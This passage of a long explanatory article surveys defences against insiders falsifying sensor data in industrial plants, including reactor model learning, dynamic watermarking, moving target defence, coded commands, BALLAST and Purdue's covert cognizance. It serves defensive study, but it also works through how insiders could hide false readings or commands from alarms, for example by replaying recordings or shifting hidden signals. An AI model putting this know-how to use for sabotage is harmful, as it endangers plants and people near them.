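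The paper lists several obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which changes often with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are behind fences, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. The paper's proof also uses a simplified model of power flow that becomes less accurate for large grids. Most of these obstacles are much lower for an insider, though, since a control-room engineer works with the current layout every day and a substation technician has the keys to the fence.

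The alarm does limit an insider who controls only some of the sensors. With the threshold at 0.51, someone who controls one thermometer can raise its reading by about 0.6 degrees without setting off the alarm, which moves the average by 0.2 degrees. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues studied attackers who stay close to the expected behaviour and keep the false information they add at each step small enough to avoid an alarm. They asked how far physics-based detection could limit the harm such attackers do. That is a better test of an alarm than whether it catches every attacker. In the pipe, the hidden error is at most a fraction of a degree if one thermometer still reports correctly, but it has no limit if the insider controls them all.

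### Learning the model of a reactor

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had H. A nuclear reactor is harder to describe, and an attacker might know only part of its design. *Effectiveness of Model-Based Defenses for Digitally Controlled Industrial Systems* (2019), by Li, Bertino and Abdel-Khalik at Purdue, tests whether the attacker's incomplete knowledge protects the plant. *Development of Defenses against False Data Injection Attacks for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a report for Sandia National Laboratories by Li, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the work.

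The 2018 report used a simplified model of Iran's Bushehr power reactor, with four equations describing the reactor's power, the fission products that release neutrons after a delay, and the amounts of iodine and xenon. Xenon absorbs neutrons, and its build-up and decay make the power rise and fall over many hours. The researchers gave a hypothetical attacker the equations but withheld three of the numbers in them, including how strongly xenon absorbs neutrons. They varied these numbers at random in 1,000 simulations, using 960 to learn how each number affects the power curve and 40 for testing. They then estimated the three numbers and used them to rebuild a power curve that almost matched the real one.

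A second experiment left out the physics. The researchers tried to predict the plant's behaviour using only simulated readings of five quantities, including pressure and total power, from a different and more detailed reactor model. They report that all of their many attempts failed. They concluded that an attacker needs the physical equations as well as neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The equations are in textbooks, and an attacker can fill in the missing details by watching the plant's readings.

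Li and colleagues also found that noisy sensors help the attacker, because false readings only have to match the true signal to within the noise. They expect any passive defence, which only watches the readings and compares them with a model, to fail eventually against a capable attacker who has the data and knows the physics.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion. The attacker knew the exact form of the equations, because the same equations had produced the data, and had to find only three numbers. A real reactor does not follow any simplified model so closely. The researchers inferred that the imitation would get past a plant's checks but did not test it against an actual alarm. The evidence that the pure data approach fails is also weak, because it rests on nine simulated cases and learning software has improved a great deal since 2018. If anything, that improvement leaves the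 defender worse off than the report suggested. Abdel-Khalik also had a commercial interest in an alternative, which gave him a reason to find passive defences inadequate.

Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a plant is safe because an insider knows most, but not all, of its design. An engineer who has worked there for years probably knows more than the study's hypothetical attacker did.

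### A key that nobody can change

To deceive the alarm, an insider must know the model and be able to alter the sensors. The plant can't change the model when an engineer leaves, as it could a password, because H comes from the pipes, pumps and wires.

A digital twin is a file, so it makes this knowledge easier to steal. Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain (2022), in *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins*, write that the more accurately a twin reflects the plant, the more easily an attacker can learn from it how the plant behaves. The accuracy that helps engineers find faults therefore also helps a hostile engineer imitate normal operation. Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain advise operators to control access to the twin and to dispose of retired twins properly, since an old copy may describe equipment that is still running.

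*Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* proposes adding extra sensors and continually altering part of the system's behaviour, so that a model the attacker learned earlier no longer fits. The paper assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and gives Maroochy as an example of someone who gained that advantage from inside. Under this defence, H becomes more like an ordinary key and has the same weakness, because whoever sets the changes knows them.

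The insider also needs the ability to alter the sensors, which is usually more practical to address because the plant can limit or withdraw it.

### Sensors beyond one person's reach

In the pipe, protecting a single thermometer is enough. Any false change that the alarm would miss has to move all three readings, so an insider who can't alter one of them can't hide a large error. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers soon worked out how many meters a grid has to protect. To ensure that every change the alarm would miss moves at least one protected meter, the operator needs at least as many protected meters as there are unknown quantities. The pipe has one unknown. The test grid has about 300, so its operator would have to protect about 300 well-chosen meters out of 1,122.

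This assumes that "protected" includes protection from the staff. Encrypting a thermometer's messages stops someone from changing them in transit, but *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) notes that heating or cooling the sensor itself gives a false reading without violating the integrity of the data. The technician who calibrates a sensor can also shift its readings. The plant therefore needs to lock the sensor away and apply two-person control to its maintenance. This is affordable for one thermometer in three, but much less so for 300 meters spread over a region.

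The path from the sensor to the alarm needs the same protection. At Natanz the false readings entered at the controller, downstream of the sensors. An alarm that got its data through that controller would have received false readings even if the sensors were perfectly protected, so a protected sensor needs its own line to a separate computer.

A plant can also add measurements of a different kind. Grid operators use phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current with very precise timing. Liu and colleagues cite work that used these units to check meters whose errors nothing else could have revealed. Two instruments from different manufacturers are unlikely to break down together, but a technician who installs and calibrates both can make them agree on a false value, so someone from another department or company has to look after the second one.

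A person can sometimes serve as the independent instrument. Langner thinks that staff at Natanz could have heard the speed attack if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall, because the attack slowed the rotors from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then brought them back up. No code in the controller could have disguised that sound. For quieter faults, an operator with a hand-held gauge can provide the same independent check, provided that the rounds are regular and someone other than the saboteur makes them.

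### Fingerprints in sensor noise

Two sensors of the same model have slightly different random errors, because no two are made exactly alike. The process also adds noise, for example when liquid sloshes in a tank. NoisePrint, a method that Ahmed and colleagues published in 2018, uses both as a fingerprint. The monitor learns each sensor's normal noise and raises an alarm if it changes. Invented readings would be too smooth, or noisy in the wrong way. *A data analytical approach for assessing the efficacy of Operational Technology*, a study of defences against insiders, cites NoisePrint. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), about a model of a research reactor, cites related work by Gkouliaras and colleagues, who used noise to detect false data in nuclear systems.

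The method assumes the insider replaces the signal. Someone who adds 10 degrees to every genuine reading leaves the noise unchanged, since the thermometers still differ from their average by 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The a = Hc change can therefore pass both the residual test and the fingerprint test.

Recordings are harder to judge because they contain the sensor's genuine noise. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) warns that an attacker can feed in data captured earlier without setting off any alarm on the network. A loop as short as Stuxnet's would repeat about 171 times an hour, and real noise almost never repeats exactly, so a simple search for repetition would probably have caught it. That search would miss a recording long enough not to repeat. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) addresses how to identify which of a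 reactor's signals are recordings when several are false at once.

Other researchers look for broken relationships between signals. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated four machine-learning detectors on a test loop for advanced reactor equipment at Argonne National Laboratory, and one of the four looks for such breaks. It should do well against an insider who alters one signal without altering the others that normally move with it, but it would find nothing wrong if the insider changed them all consistently. Some defenders therefore add their own signals to the plant's natural ones, either as watermarks in the commands or, in covert cognizance, hidden in the data.

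Sensors drift as they age, and technicians replace them, so somebody also has to record new fingerprints from time to time. If a hostile technician does that job, the monitor will learn a false signal as the normal one.

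## Watermarked control signals and the person who knows the watermark

A recording can't respond to later events. In 2009 the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli relied on this fact to detect replayed sensor readings, the trick Stuxnet used at Natanz. Their controller adds a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands and then checks that the readings respond to it.

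A replay attack takes little skill. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that the attacker needs no model of the plant, only the ability to record its readings and play them back later. In a summary for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compared the attack to intruders replaying security video. The recorded readings have the same statistics as live ones, so a model-based alarm may miss them. In some plants, a small mismatch between the recording and the controller's estimate grows until the alarm goes off. In others, the mismatch dies away, and the alarm then goes off no more often than it would without an attack.

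*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) compares the watermark to a nonce, a random number that a computer sends to check that the reply is fresh. A plant's sensors can register a slight change in temperature or flow, though they can't read a number and repeat it.

### Coin tosses in a heater

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a steady temperature. Every second it tosses a virtual coin and adds one unit of heating power for heads or removes one for tails. This raises or lowers the next reading by 0.5 degrees. Draughts, sensor noise and other disturbances also move each reading at random, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so nobody watching the screen would notice the effect of the coin tosses.

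The controller has a record of its coin tosses. It subtracts the temperature that the model predicts without the watermark from each reading, multiplies the difference by +1 for heads or −1 for tails, and averages the results over 100 seconds.

- genuine readings: each result is 0.5 plus noise, so the average is about 0.5
- a recording: the readings follow old tosses, which match the new ones only half the time, so the average is about 0
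- spread of the average: 1/√100 = 0.1, and slightly more for a recording

An alarm that sounds when the average falls below 0.25 would miss about 1 recording in 80, but it would also sound for about 1 in 160 batches of genuine readings, or five times a day. Averaging over 400 seconds halves the spread and cuts false alarms to about one in 40 years, provided that the noise follows a bell curve. Detecting a recording then takes nearly seven minutes.

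### What the watermark costs

The watermark makes the controller disturb its own plant. In the example, it raises the typical temperature deviation from 1 degree to √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12 degrees. A watermark half as strong would raise it only to 1.03 degrees, but the alarm would need four times as many readings to be equally reliable.

The same trade-off holds in general. Liu, Mo and Johansson report that the loss in control quality and the strength of the alarm's response to a replay both grow in proportion to the watermark's variance, so engineers can choose how much control quality to give up but can't avoid giving up some. In a plant with several pumps or valves, they can also choose how to spread the watermark among them. The best design puts all the randomness into a single fixed combination of them.

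Some designers switch the watermark on only part of the time. Others mark each sensor's output instead and remove the mark when the reading arrives, so the mark doesn't affect the control. But a mark that the sensor's electronics add after measuring can't reveal that somebody has warmed the thermometer.

### When every sensor may be false

Mo and Sinopoli started with attacks that replay recorded sensor readings. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, asked what a watermark can do against any false readings, even if an attacker controls every sensor and the sensors all collude. They cite the Maroochy case as a reason to doubt credentials at this level of a plant, and write that "Any authorized party is also a potential adversary".

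Their simplest plant has one sensor and one actuator:

x[t+1] = a·x[t] + b·u[t] + w[t+1]

Here x is the true state, u the command, w random noise, and a and b constants that describe the plant. Someone who controls the sensor and knows a, b and the control rule can work out every command in advance. They can then simulate a healthy plant with invented noise and report its output. No alarm can expose this, because the invented noise could have been the real noise.

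To prevent it, the actuator adds a private random number, e[t], to each command. It discloses the distribution of these numbers but never the numbers themselves. It then runs two tests on the reported readings. One subtracts the watermark's expected effect from each deviation and checks that the remainder is as large, on average, as the plant's natural noise. The other checks that the full deviations are as large, on average, as the noise and the watermark's effect together.

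For the heater, the average squared deviation should be 1 in the first test and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 in the other.

| Readings | Watermark subtracted (should be 1.00) | Not subtracted (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| A recording | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Invented, with natural noise | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Invented, with reduced noise | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Invented by someone who sees the watermark | 1.00 | 1.25 |

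A recording passes the test that doesn't subtract the watermark, because an old watermark is as large as a new one. A forger who reduces the noise can pass the test that does subtract it, but then fails the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that readings that pass both tests can differ from honest ones only by a distortion with zero average power. The forger sees only the sum of the noise and the watermark, and so can't alter one without disturbing the other. In a stable plant, a forger who stays undetected therefore can't make the control worse, on average, than the watermark already does.

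The proof averages over unlimited time, so a one-minute burst of false readings adds nothing to the average, though a minute may be enough to burst a pipe. A real alarm has to judge a limited number of readings, so it reacts with a delay and sometimes sounds falsely. The proof also assumes that the plant follows known linear equations and that the actuators are honest. POWER's *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists tests of the method on realistic systems, such as the automatic control of power generation and the electronics that connect small energy sources to the grid.

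With dynamic watermarking, the operator of the large test grid in the previous section would not need to protect any meters, but would have to trust the actuators and whoever looks after them. The theorem therefore would not have covered Maroochy, where Boden sent false commands to the pumping stations.

### Insiders who get past the watermark

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. Someone who reads the watermark as the controller generates it can add the right response to invented readings and pass both tests. Griffioen and colleagues use the term "root of trust" for the component on which everything else depends. For a watermark, this is the pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. A person who knows the program and the seed can calculate every future watermark value without further access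 to the controller.

The method replaces one secret, the plant's model, with another, the live watermark. The new secret is easier to manage because the plant can change the watermark's seed in seconds when an engineer leaves.

The watermark therefore stops insiders who know the model but can't see the live signal. One example is a former control engineer who knows every equation but no longer has access to the controller, if the plant has changed the seed. Another is a current technician who can falsify all the sensors but can't reach the controller or the line that carries its commands. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* considers a stronger attacker, who knows the plant and can also see some of the live commands and sensor readings. It proposes a more robust watermark against this attacker, so a partial view of the signals need not be enough to defeat the method.

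Watermarking does not stop the engineer who maintains the generator, or an administrator who can read the controller's memory. It also does not stop an electrician who clamps a meter to the heater's cable, because the watermark is a real change in power that the meter will show.

An insider who can alter commands as well as readings doesn't need to see the watermark. Suppose the insider secretly adds 20 units of heating power, which raises the temperature by 10 degrees, and subtracts 10 from each genuine reading. The readings that reach the controller still contain the response to every coin toss, so the watermark check finds nothing wrong while the tank overheats. Griffioen and colleagues show that in a linear system this works perfectly for any sequence of false commands, provided the attacker knows the model exactly.

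A plant can reduce its dependence on whoever maintains the generator. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's scheme, the actuator both creates the watermark and tests for it, so no person has to know the values. A sealed unit could draw its random numbers from electrical noise and have no seed to steal. Or two departments could each run a generator that adds its own watermark and checks only for it. An engineer who knew only one watermark would fail the other department's check. But the second watermark would disturb the water as much as the first, and the electrician's meter would still show the sum of the two.

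### Changing the plant so that old knowledge expires

The insider who added 20 units of heat had to know that each unit raises the temperature by half a degree. Moving target defence makes that figure unreliable through the continual changes described in the previous section. Suppose the controller has switched to a setting in which each unit raises the temperature by only 0.4 degrees. The extra 20 units then raise it by 8 degrees, the insider still subtracts 10, and the readings come out 2 degrees too low. That error is twice the normal noise, so an alarm that averages a few readings will catch it.

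Griffioen and colleagues therefore recommend a moving target where an attacker may control both commands and sensors, and a watermark where only the sensors are at risk. Changing the plant to create a moving target can make it run less well, as a watermark does. An alternative is to leave the plant unchanged and attach a small extra system whose behaviour keeps changing, so that the alarm can monitor that system's readings for signs of tampering.

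*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) describes a defense in which the operator changes only the alarm's threshold, which lies outside the control loop and so does not disturb it. The attacker in the model knows the plant, the controller, the noise and the list of possible thresholds, but not the current threshold. Suppose the thermometer alarm from the previous section switches at random between its two thresholds, 0.30 and 0.51. An insider who controls one thermometer must then keep the false change to about 0.4 degrees, instead of 0.6, or risk discovery, and the staff get fewer false alarms than with 0.30 alone. Umsonst and colleagues calculated how often to use each threshold and tested their method on a simulated process with four tanks. The method would not help against someone who falsifies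 all three thermometers consistently.

Like the watermark, a moving target depends on its random number generator and works best against people who have left.

### A code that the attacker may know

*A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Taheri, Khorasani and Meskin, 2025) departs from this pattern by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence. It addresses covert attacks, in which someone injects false commands and subtracts their effects from the readings.

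They first used a mathematical model of a fighter aircraft with four actuators and three sensors to work out which communication channels such an attacker has to control. The first actuator affects only the first sensor, so an attacker who takes it over has to falsify just one reading. Each of the other three affects all the sensors, so an attacker who wants to send arbitrary commands to any of them has to falsify all three readings.

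Their defence places an encoder at the control centre and a decoder at the plant. The encoder mixes the commands for the different actuators and the decoder separates them, so genuine commands arrive unchanged and control doesn't suffer. The decoder also transforms any false command inserted on the way, turning it into a different mixture of movements. The designers choose the code so that any such mixture shows up in one of two protected sensors, no later than the second reading it can affect. Even an attacker who knows the full code can't find a false command that avoids both sensors.

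The scheme needs one input channel and two output channels that the attacker cannot alter. In the simulation, the attacker controlled three actuators and one sensor. Without the code, the attacker could choose commands whose effects cancelled out at the two protected sensors, and falsify the third sensor's readings to hide the remaining effects. The code made the attack visible. The proof ignores noise, but the simulation included it. Nobody has shown that the scheme works on a real aircraft or plant.

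For an organisation worried about its own staff, this is better than a secret signal, because an engineer who knows the code cannot exploit it without access to the protected channels. Three channels are also few enough to lock away and put under two-person control. However, the code protects only the stretch between the encoder and the decoder. A technician who moves a valve by hand acts beyond the decoder, so the code does not scramble that movement. If an operator at the control centre orders something harmful, the system will encode, decode and carry out the order. The protected sensors would then show the true result to any colleagues who are watching.

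### Checking that the defence itself is safe

Frequent changes can also damage the plant they are meant to protect. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk in a defence that keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's controllers, so that an intruder has less time to map the network. A badly timed change can delay a message to a valve that is about to close.

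The BALLAST program decides when to change the addresses, on average about every 160 seconds. Before each change, a digital twin forecasts the plant's readings. If the forecast comes too close to the safe limits, the program keeps the old addresses for another interval. It rejects roughly one proposed change in ten. Messages already on their way can still use the old addresses for 16 milliseconds after a change.

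The researchers tested BALLAST on a simulation of SWaT, a water treatment testbed, in 50 runs of 30 minutes. In each run, an intruder sent 3,600 probes to find the controllers. With fixed addresses, 99.5 per cent of the probes reached a live address, because the intruder found every controller within 13 seconds and then aimed only at those. With BALLAST, 14.8 per cent did. Another method, which learns when to change addresses but has no twin, reduced this slightly further, to 12.4 per cent, but it pushed the water's acidity outside the safe range five times in the 50 runs, while BALLAST never did. Random address changes caused 18 violations and left the process much further from its targets than having no defence did.

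The difference between five violations and none is not conclusive. The researchers calculate that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 18, and that the true rate of violations with BALLAST could be as high as 5.8 per cent per run. Their own simulations support the twin more strongly, because the same program caused eight violations when they removed the twin's power to veto changes. An outdated twin gives less protection, and one violation occurred when the researchers made it misjudge a pump's efficiency by 10 per cent. They have not tried BALLAST on industrial equipment, and warn that some commercial network switches may be too slow for it.

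BALLAST does little against insiders, as Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge. It changes only the addresses visible on the network. The controllers keep their real ones, because industrial equipment often has them permanently programmed in. Someone who learned a controller's real address while working at the plant can therefore still use it to open a valve from a machine that the network accepts. The design also assumes that the attacker can't alter the program that changes the addresses, but an administrator in Rhyne's position could.

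## Covert cognizance: signals taken from the plant's own noise

A watermark gives no protection against someone who can read it or who knows the seed used to generate it. Covert cognizance is meant to work without any person holding the secret. Abdel-Khalik developed it at Purdue with Arvind Sundaram, then his doctoral student. The plant's hardware draws random numbers from its own noise, and software uses them to hide information about one component in another component's data. A forger who doesn't know the numbers should be unable to produce data that pass the check.

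Early versions still relied on people. In 2018 Purdue Research Foundation announced that operators could make the covert signals nearly impossible to work out by continually changing them, but an operator who chose the changes would presumably have known them. In their Sandia report the same year, Li and colleagues said designers should assume that the attacker has the plant's design, its raw data, the physics models and even the algorithms behind the signals. They reasoned that most breaches involve insiders, so a defence that depends on hiding how it works will eventually fail. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, under which only the key has to stay secret. By 2021, according to Purdue University, the key came from the hardware, for example from small fluctuations in temperature or power consumption.

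### Finding room for a hidden signal

The signal must be placed where it will not disturb the plant. Control software handles thousands of variables, but only a fraction of them affect its results, so small changes to the rest do not alter what the pumps and valves do.

In the simplest case, the controller multiplies a list of readings, y, by a table of numbers, K, to get its command, u:

u = Ky

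If a list of changes, n, has the property that Kn = 0, then

K(y + n) = Ky + Kn = Ky

and the command stays the same. Mathematicians call the set of all such lists the null space of K. The forger in the electricity grid chose changes that the alarm could not detect. Here the defender chooses changes that the controller does not use.

Real plants rarely have a single, simple K, so the patent on the method, *System Architecture and Method of Processing Data Therein* (Abdel-Khalik, 2021), instead describes software that runs a model of the plant many times with randomised values, covering both normal operation and accidents. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then breaks the results into patterns and ranks them by how much of the variation they explain. The first few patterns describe the plant's main behaviour. The last ones are no larger than ordinary sensor noise, and the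 software can hide a signal there. A signal hidden in a flow meter's readings, for example, has to vary by about as much as the meter's normal noise.

The simulated reactor data in the 2018 report give an idea of how much room the defender has. Li and colleagues ran nine cases, which produced 45 curves. Five or six patterns were enough to rebuild all 45 with an error of about 1 per cent, but reducing the error to 0.1 per cent took more patterns. If the sensors' noise is around 1 per cent, it hides these extra patterns, and the defender can use them. Noisier sensors give the defender more room, although they also make an attacker's imitation easier.

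They then tried hiding small random changes in the speed of a simulated liquid flowing through a pipe with two side openings. When they repeated the decomposition, as an attacker might, the dominant patterns looked the same as before. Differences appeared only among the weak patterns, at the level of the noise.

### A toy case with two flow meters

The following example is simpler than the actual Purdue algorithm. Two identical pipes carry water to a steam generator, and the controller uses only the total flow, 100 litres a second. If the software adds 0.2 to one reading and subtracts 0.2 from the other, the readings become 50.2 and 49.8 and the total is still 100. The 0.2 is a random number, d, so a forger with a perfect model of the plant can calculate the total but not d.

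The software can also use d to carry information. Sundaram, in *Embedding Intelligence in Industrial Systems*, describes storing a record of the reactor's power in the data of the steam generator. Suppose the power is 98 per cent. The toy software hides it as follows:

- the hardware's noise supplies a random number from 0 to 100, say 56
- power plus random number: 98 + 56 = 154, and subtracting 101, because the result is over 100, gives 53
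- converted to a small flow: d = (53 − 50) ÷ 100 = 0.03
- flow readings: 50.03 and 49.97

The receiving component has the same random number. It halves the difference between the two readings to get 0.03, reverses the steps and recovers 98.

Suppose a forger wants the operators to push the reactor beyond its permitted power, the danger Sundaram had in mind. The forger makes the power reading show 90 per cent while the reactor is at 98.

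| What the forger changes | Power shown | Flow readings | Total flow | Power recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 50.03 and 49.97 | 100 | 98 |
| The power only | 90 | 50.03 and 49.97 | 100 | 98 |
| The power, with invented flows | 90 | 50.00 and 50.00 | 100 | 95 |
| The power, with each flow shifted by 0.08 | 90 | 49.95 and 50.05 | 100 | 90 |

In the second and third rows, the recovered power does not match the power on the screen, so the check fails. Invented flows would match by luck 1 time in 101, and ten times in a row about once in 100 billion billion attempts. Replaying a recording does no better, because the hardware supplies a new random number for every reading.

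The example ignores some practical difficulties. It overwrites the real difference between the two pipes, which must be small enough that losing it doesn't matter. Real noise clusters around its average, so a signal that takes every value equally often might stand out. The equipment must also transmit enough decimal places. If it rounds each reading to the nearest 0.05, d can take only 21 values instead of 101, and a forger guesses correctly about five times as often.

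### What a one-time pad guarantees

Adding a new random number to every message is called a one-time pad, or Vernam cipher. Shannon proved that the result reveals nothing about the message to anyone without the random numbers, however much computing power they have. This holds only if the numbers are truly random, as long as the message, secret, and used only once. CERIAS bases the security of covert cognizance on this guarantee. That guarantee would address the 2018 report's worry that a hostile state with enough computers can eventually get past passphrases and private keys.

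Shannon's proof covers reading a message but not altering one, which is what a forger wants to do. In the last row of the table, the forger knows how the toy software works but not the random number. The false power is 8 lower than the real one, so the forger also lowers the hidden value by 8, by subtracting 0.08 from the first flow reading and adding it to the second. The receiving component recovers 90 and detects nothing wrong. An insider who had read the software's manual could do this.

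Cryptographers solved this problem with one-time authentication codes, which use two secret random numbers for each message. In the toy case, the software would multiply the power by the first number, add the second, and subtract 101 as often as necessary. With 29 and 56:

- power 98: 29 × 98 + 56 = 2,898, which leaves 70
- power 90: 29 × 90 + 56 = 2,666, which leaves 40

The forger now has to change 70 into 40, and the size of that change depends on the multiplier, 29. Someone who knows the real power and sees the 70, but doesn't know the multiplier, has a 1 in 100 chance of making the right change.

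The Purdue method may include a protection of this kind. Sundaram and Abdel-Khalik describe storing information with randomised mathematical operators, and the 2018 report also proposes choosing the patterns that carry the signal at random. A forger who doesn't know where the signal is cannot shift it by the right amount. But a secret location protects the data as the multiplier does only if it changes as often. An engineer who sets it once during installation knows it from then on.

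### Rejecting and repairing false data

The patent applies the check to both sensor readings on their way to the controller and commands on their way to the equipment, so a pump could reject a command that someone had altered in transit. The software compares any discrepancy with the plant's normal noise and with the expected signal.

Most defences only raise an alarm. Covert cognizance can also keep the system running on the hidden copy. In the toy case, the controller would ignore the false 90 and use the recovered 98. Sundaram contrasts this with the way operators often respond to a cyberattack, which is to shut the system down until specialists have isolated the attack and restored the system.

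Automatic repair can also cause harm. If the receiving component lost one message, it might match every later message with the wrong random number, recover nonsense and throw away good readings. Designers can prevent this by numbering the messages. They also have to protect the hidden copy better than the original, because a forger who could write to it would control a value that takes precedence over the plant's sensor readings.

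According to Purdue University's *Purdue NE startup wins top tech prize* (2024), Sundaram wants the recovery to happen quietly so that the attacker doesn't learn of it. This makes sense against an outsider, but if the attacker may be working in the control room, the plant has to decide who should receive the alert. It could go to a security team elsewhere, but someone still has to tell the honest operators that a reading on their screens is false.

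### The published tests

Sundaram and Abdel-Khalik set out the theory in the CERIAS project's first full paper on covert cognizance, published in *Nuclear Technology* in 2021. They demonstrated it on a simulated reactor with two connected parts, a core that produces heat and a steam generator. The goal was for each part's model to keep track of that part's state without extra variables, extra lines of code or ordinary log files, any of which an insider might notice. In the introduction they call this a "secure incorruptible memory" of what the model has done. A successful demonstration shows that the data have room for such a memory, but not how often a determined forger would get past it.

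A second experiment, also from 2021, tested whether a neural network could detect the hidden signal. The two researchers trained a long short-term memory network, a 1990s design that learns patterns in sequences, on many samples of simulated reactor data, each labelled as original or as carrying the signal. They also planned tests with a pair of competing networks, one to produce imitations and the other to recognise them. They presented the work as a validation of the method. If the hidden values have the same statistics as the noise they replace, no network can do better than chance, which means being right about half the time when there are equal numbers of each kind of sample.

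Sundaram and Abdel-Khalik thought an attacker was unlikely to have labelled samples, but supplied them to make the test harder. An insider could probably get them easily, because a plant's archives would contain years of readings from before the installation. The test was therefore more realistic than its designers suggested.

It was also narrower than the one Li and colleagues proposed in 2018. They wanted to give a hypothetical attacker more and more access, up to the defence's own algorithms, and see whether the attacker could drive the plant outside its limits and deceive the operators into leaving it there. Recognising a signal is only part of that task. The forger in the last row of the toy table already knew where the signal was and succeeded by altering it.

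CERIAS also lists a 2020 study with Oussama Ashy on how well active defences, which add signals to the data, work against insiders. The study came out eight months before the first full paper on covert cognizance, so it is more relevant to the general approach than to the finished method.

*Data recovery via covert cognizance for unattended operational resilience* (Sundaram, Abdel-Khalik and Roberson, 2022) tested the repair function on a simulated small modular reactor. The paper focuses on reactors that run with few or no staff on site, where nobody is at hand to notice a false reading. Such reactors would run at steady power most of the time, but the researchers simulated changing conditions, in which the hidden copy has to keep up with the readings. They added their software to a PI controller, a common type that responds to both the current error and the accumulated error.

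They set out to show, while the simulation ran, that the signal did not affect operation, that pattern-recognition software could not find it, and that the controller could recover corrupted data. They expect their software to work on other advanced reactors too. Recovering data is easier in a simulation than in a plant, because the simulated reactor follows its equations exactly and its sensors never drift.

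### The company and the search for a pilot plant

All of these tests used simulations. In 2021 the team planned to build a software toolkit for test beds at CERIAS and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where real sensors and actuators work with software that imitates a large industrial system. A trial on a working reactor also seems possible. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) describes tests of a different kind of detector, based on machine learning, on a live research reactor.

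Abdel-Khalik applied for the patent in March 2019, and the US patent office granted it to Purdue Research Foundation two years later. Money from the Sandia contract helped pay for the invention, so the US government has certain rights in it. Abdel-Khalik and Sundaram founded Covert Defenses LLC, which licenses the technology from Purdue, according to Purdue University's *Covert Defenses among three Purdue startups taking 1st place*. In June 2024 the company won $10,000 in a pitch competition in Indiana.

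At the time, the company hoped the prize would help it find pilot partners in defence and among makers of control systems. It offers the product for factories, pipelines and military drones, and also sees offensive uses, such as deception and covert communication. Its founders promise that a compromised system will keep running with no downtime, but nobody has yet published a trial in a working plant that supports this.

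### Noise that nobody can predict

Abdel-Khalik's defense against hostile insiders relies on noise that he says even an insider couldn't know. "There's no way I would know what the noise of the system is", he said in Purdue University's 2021 account, because the system records it automatically and adds it to the signal.

He is right that an insider cannot predict the noise. Even a control engineer who knows every equation of the plant cannot predict the next fluctuation in a circuit. This makes the noise an improvement on a watermark computed from a seed.

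But an insider may be able to read noise they cannot predict. Automatic recording puts the random numbers in a computer's memory, at least for a moment, and an administrator may have access to that memory. The receiving component also needs the numbers to check the data, so the plant has to store them in two places or send them from one to the other. An insider could look for the numbers in either copy or on the line between them.

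The choice of noise also matters. An electrician can measure a machine's power consumption with a meter, and anybody can put a second thermometer beside the first. Neither measurement would match the original exactly, but a close approximation could greatly reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs. Noise inside a single chip is much harder to measure from outside.

The plant also needs a lot of randomness. The toy case uses two random numbers for every reading, which comes to about 13 random bits a second for each pair of flow meters, or roughly 1.1 million a day. A temperature that drifts by a fraction of a degree a minute might supply only one or two unpredictable bits a minute. A program can stretch a few random bits into many, but then the security depends on the starting value, as it does for a watermark, and Shannon's guarantee no longer applies. Electronic noise in a chip can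 supply millions of random bits a second.

### Secrets that no person sees

Sealed hardware can close most of these gaps. For example, the security keys that some people plug into a laptop to log in generate a secret internally and have no command for exporting it, so nobody, including the owner, ever sees it. A sensor could contain a similar chip that draws random numbers from its own circuits, uses them to mark each reading, and then erases them.

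The chips in the sensor and the receiving component would still have to share their random numbers. They can do this by exchanging messages that are useless to an eavesdropper to agree on a secret, then using that secret to encrypt the random numbers. This method lacks the absolute guarantee of the one-time pad because it relies on mathematical problems that are very hard, but not impossible, to solve. It is a good compromise for operators worried about their own technicians, who are more likely to copy a file than to break modern cryptography.

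When a technician replaces a worn-out sensor, someone also has to pair the new chip with the receiving component so that the component accepts it as genuine. A hostile technician could pair the component with a laptop instead, and the laptop could then send invented readings with valid marks, even though no person had seen the secret. The plant can require two people for each pairing. Because sensors last for years, this would cost much less than having two people present for every shift.

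Someone who controls a chip's input can get false readings marked as genuine without learning the chip's secret. If a technician disconnects the thermometer from the chip and connects a device that always supplies 290 degrees, the chip will mark each 290 as genuine. The chip and the sensing element therefore have to be in the same sealed case.

### Who sets it up and who can switch it off

CERIAS calls the method "human-free", but that describes its daily operation better than its installation. Under the patent, someone has to supply an engineering model of the plant, run the simulations and choose the patterns that will carry the signal. Abdel-Khalik proposes choosing them with an encrypted formula that switches each pattern on or off. With 40 patterns there are 2^40 possible selections, or about 1.1 trillion, but anyone who holds the formula's key does not have to guess which one is in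 use.

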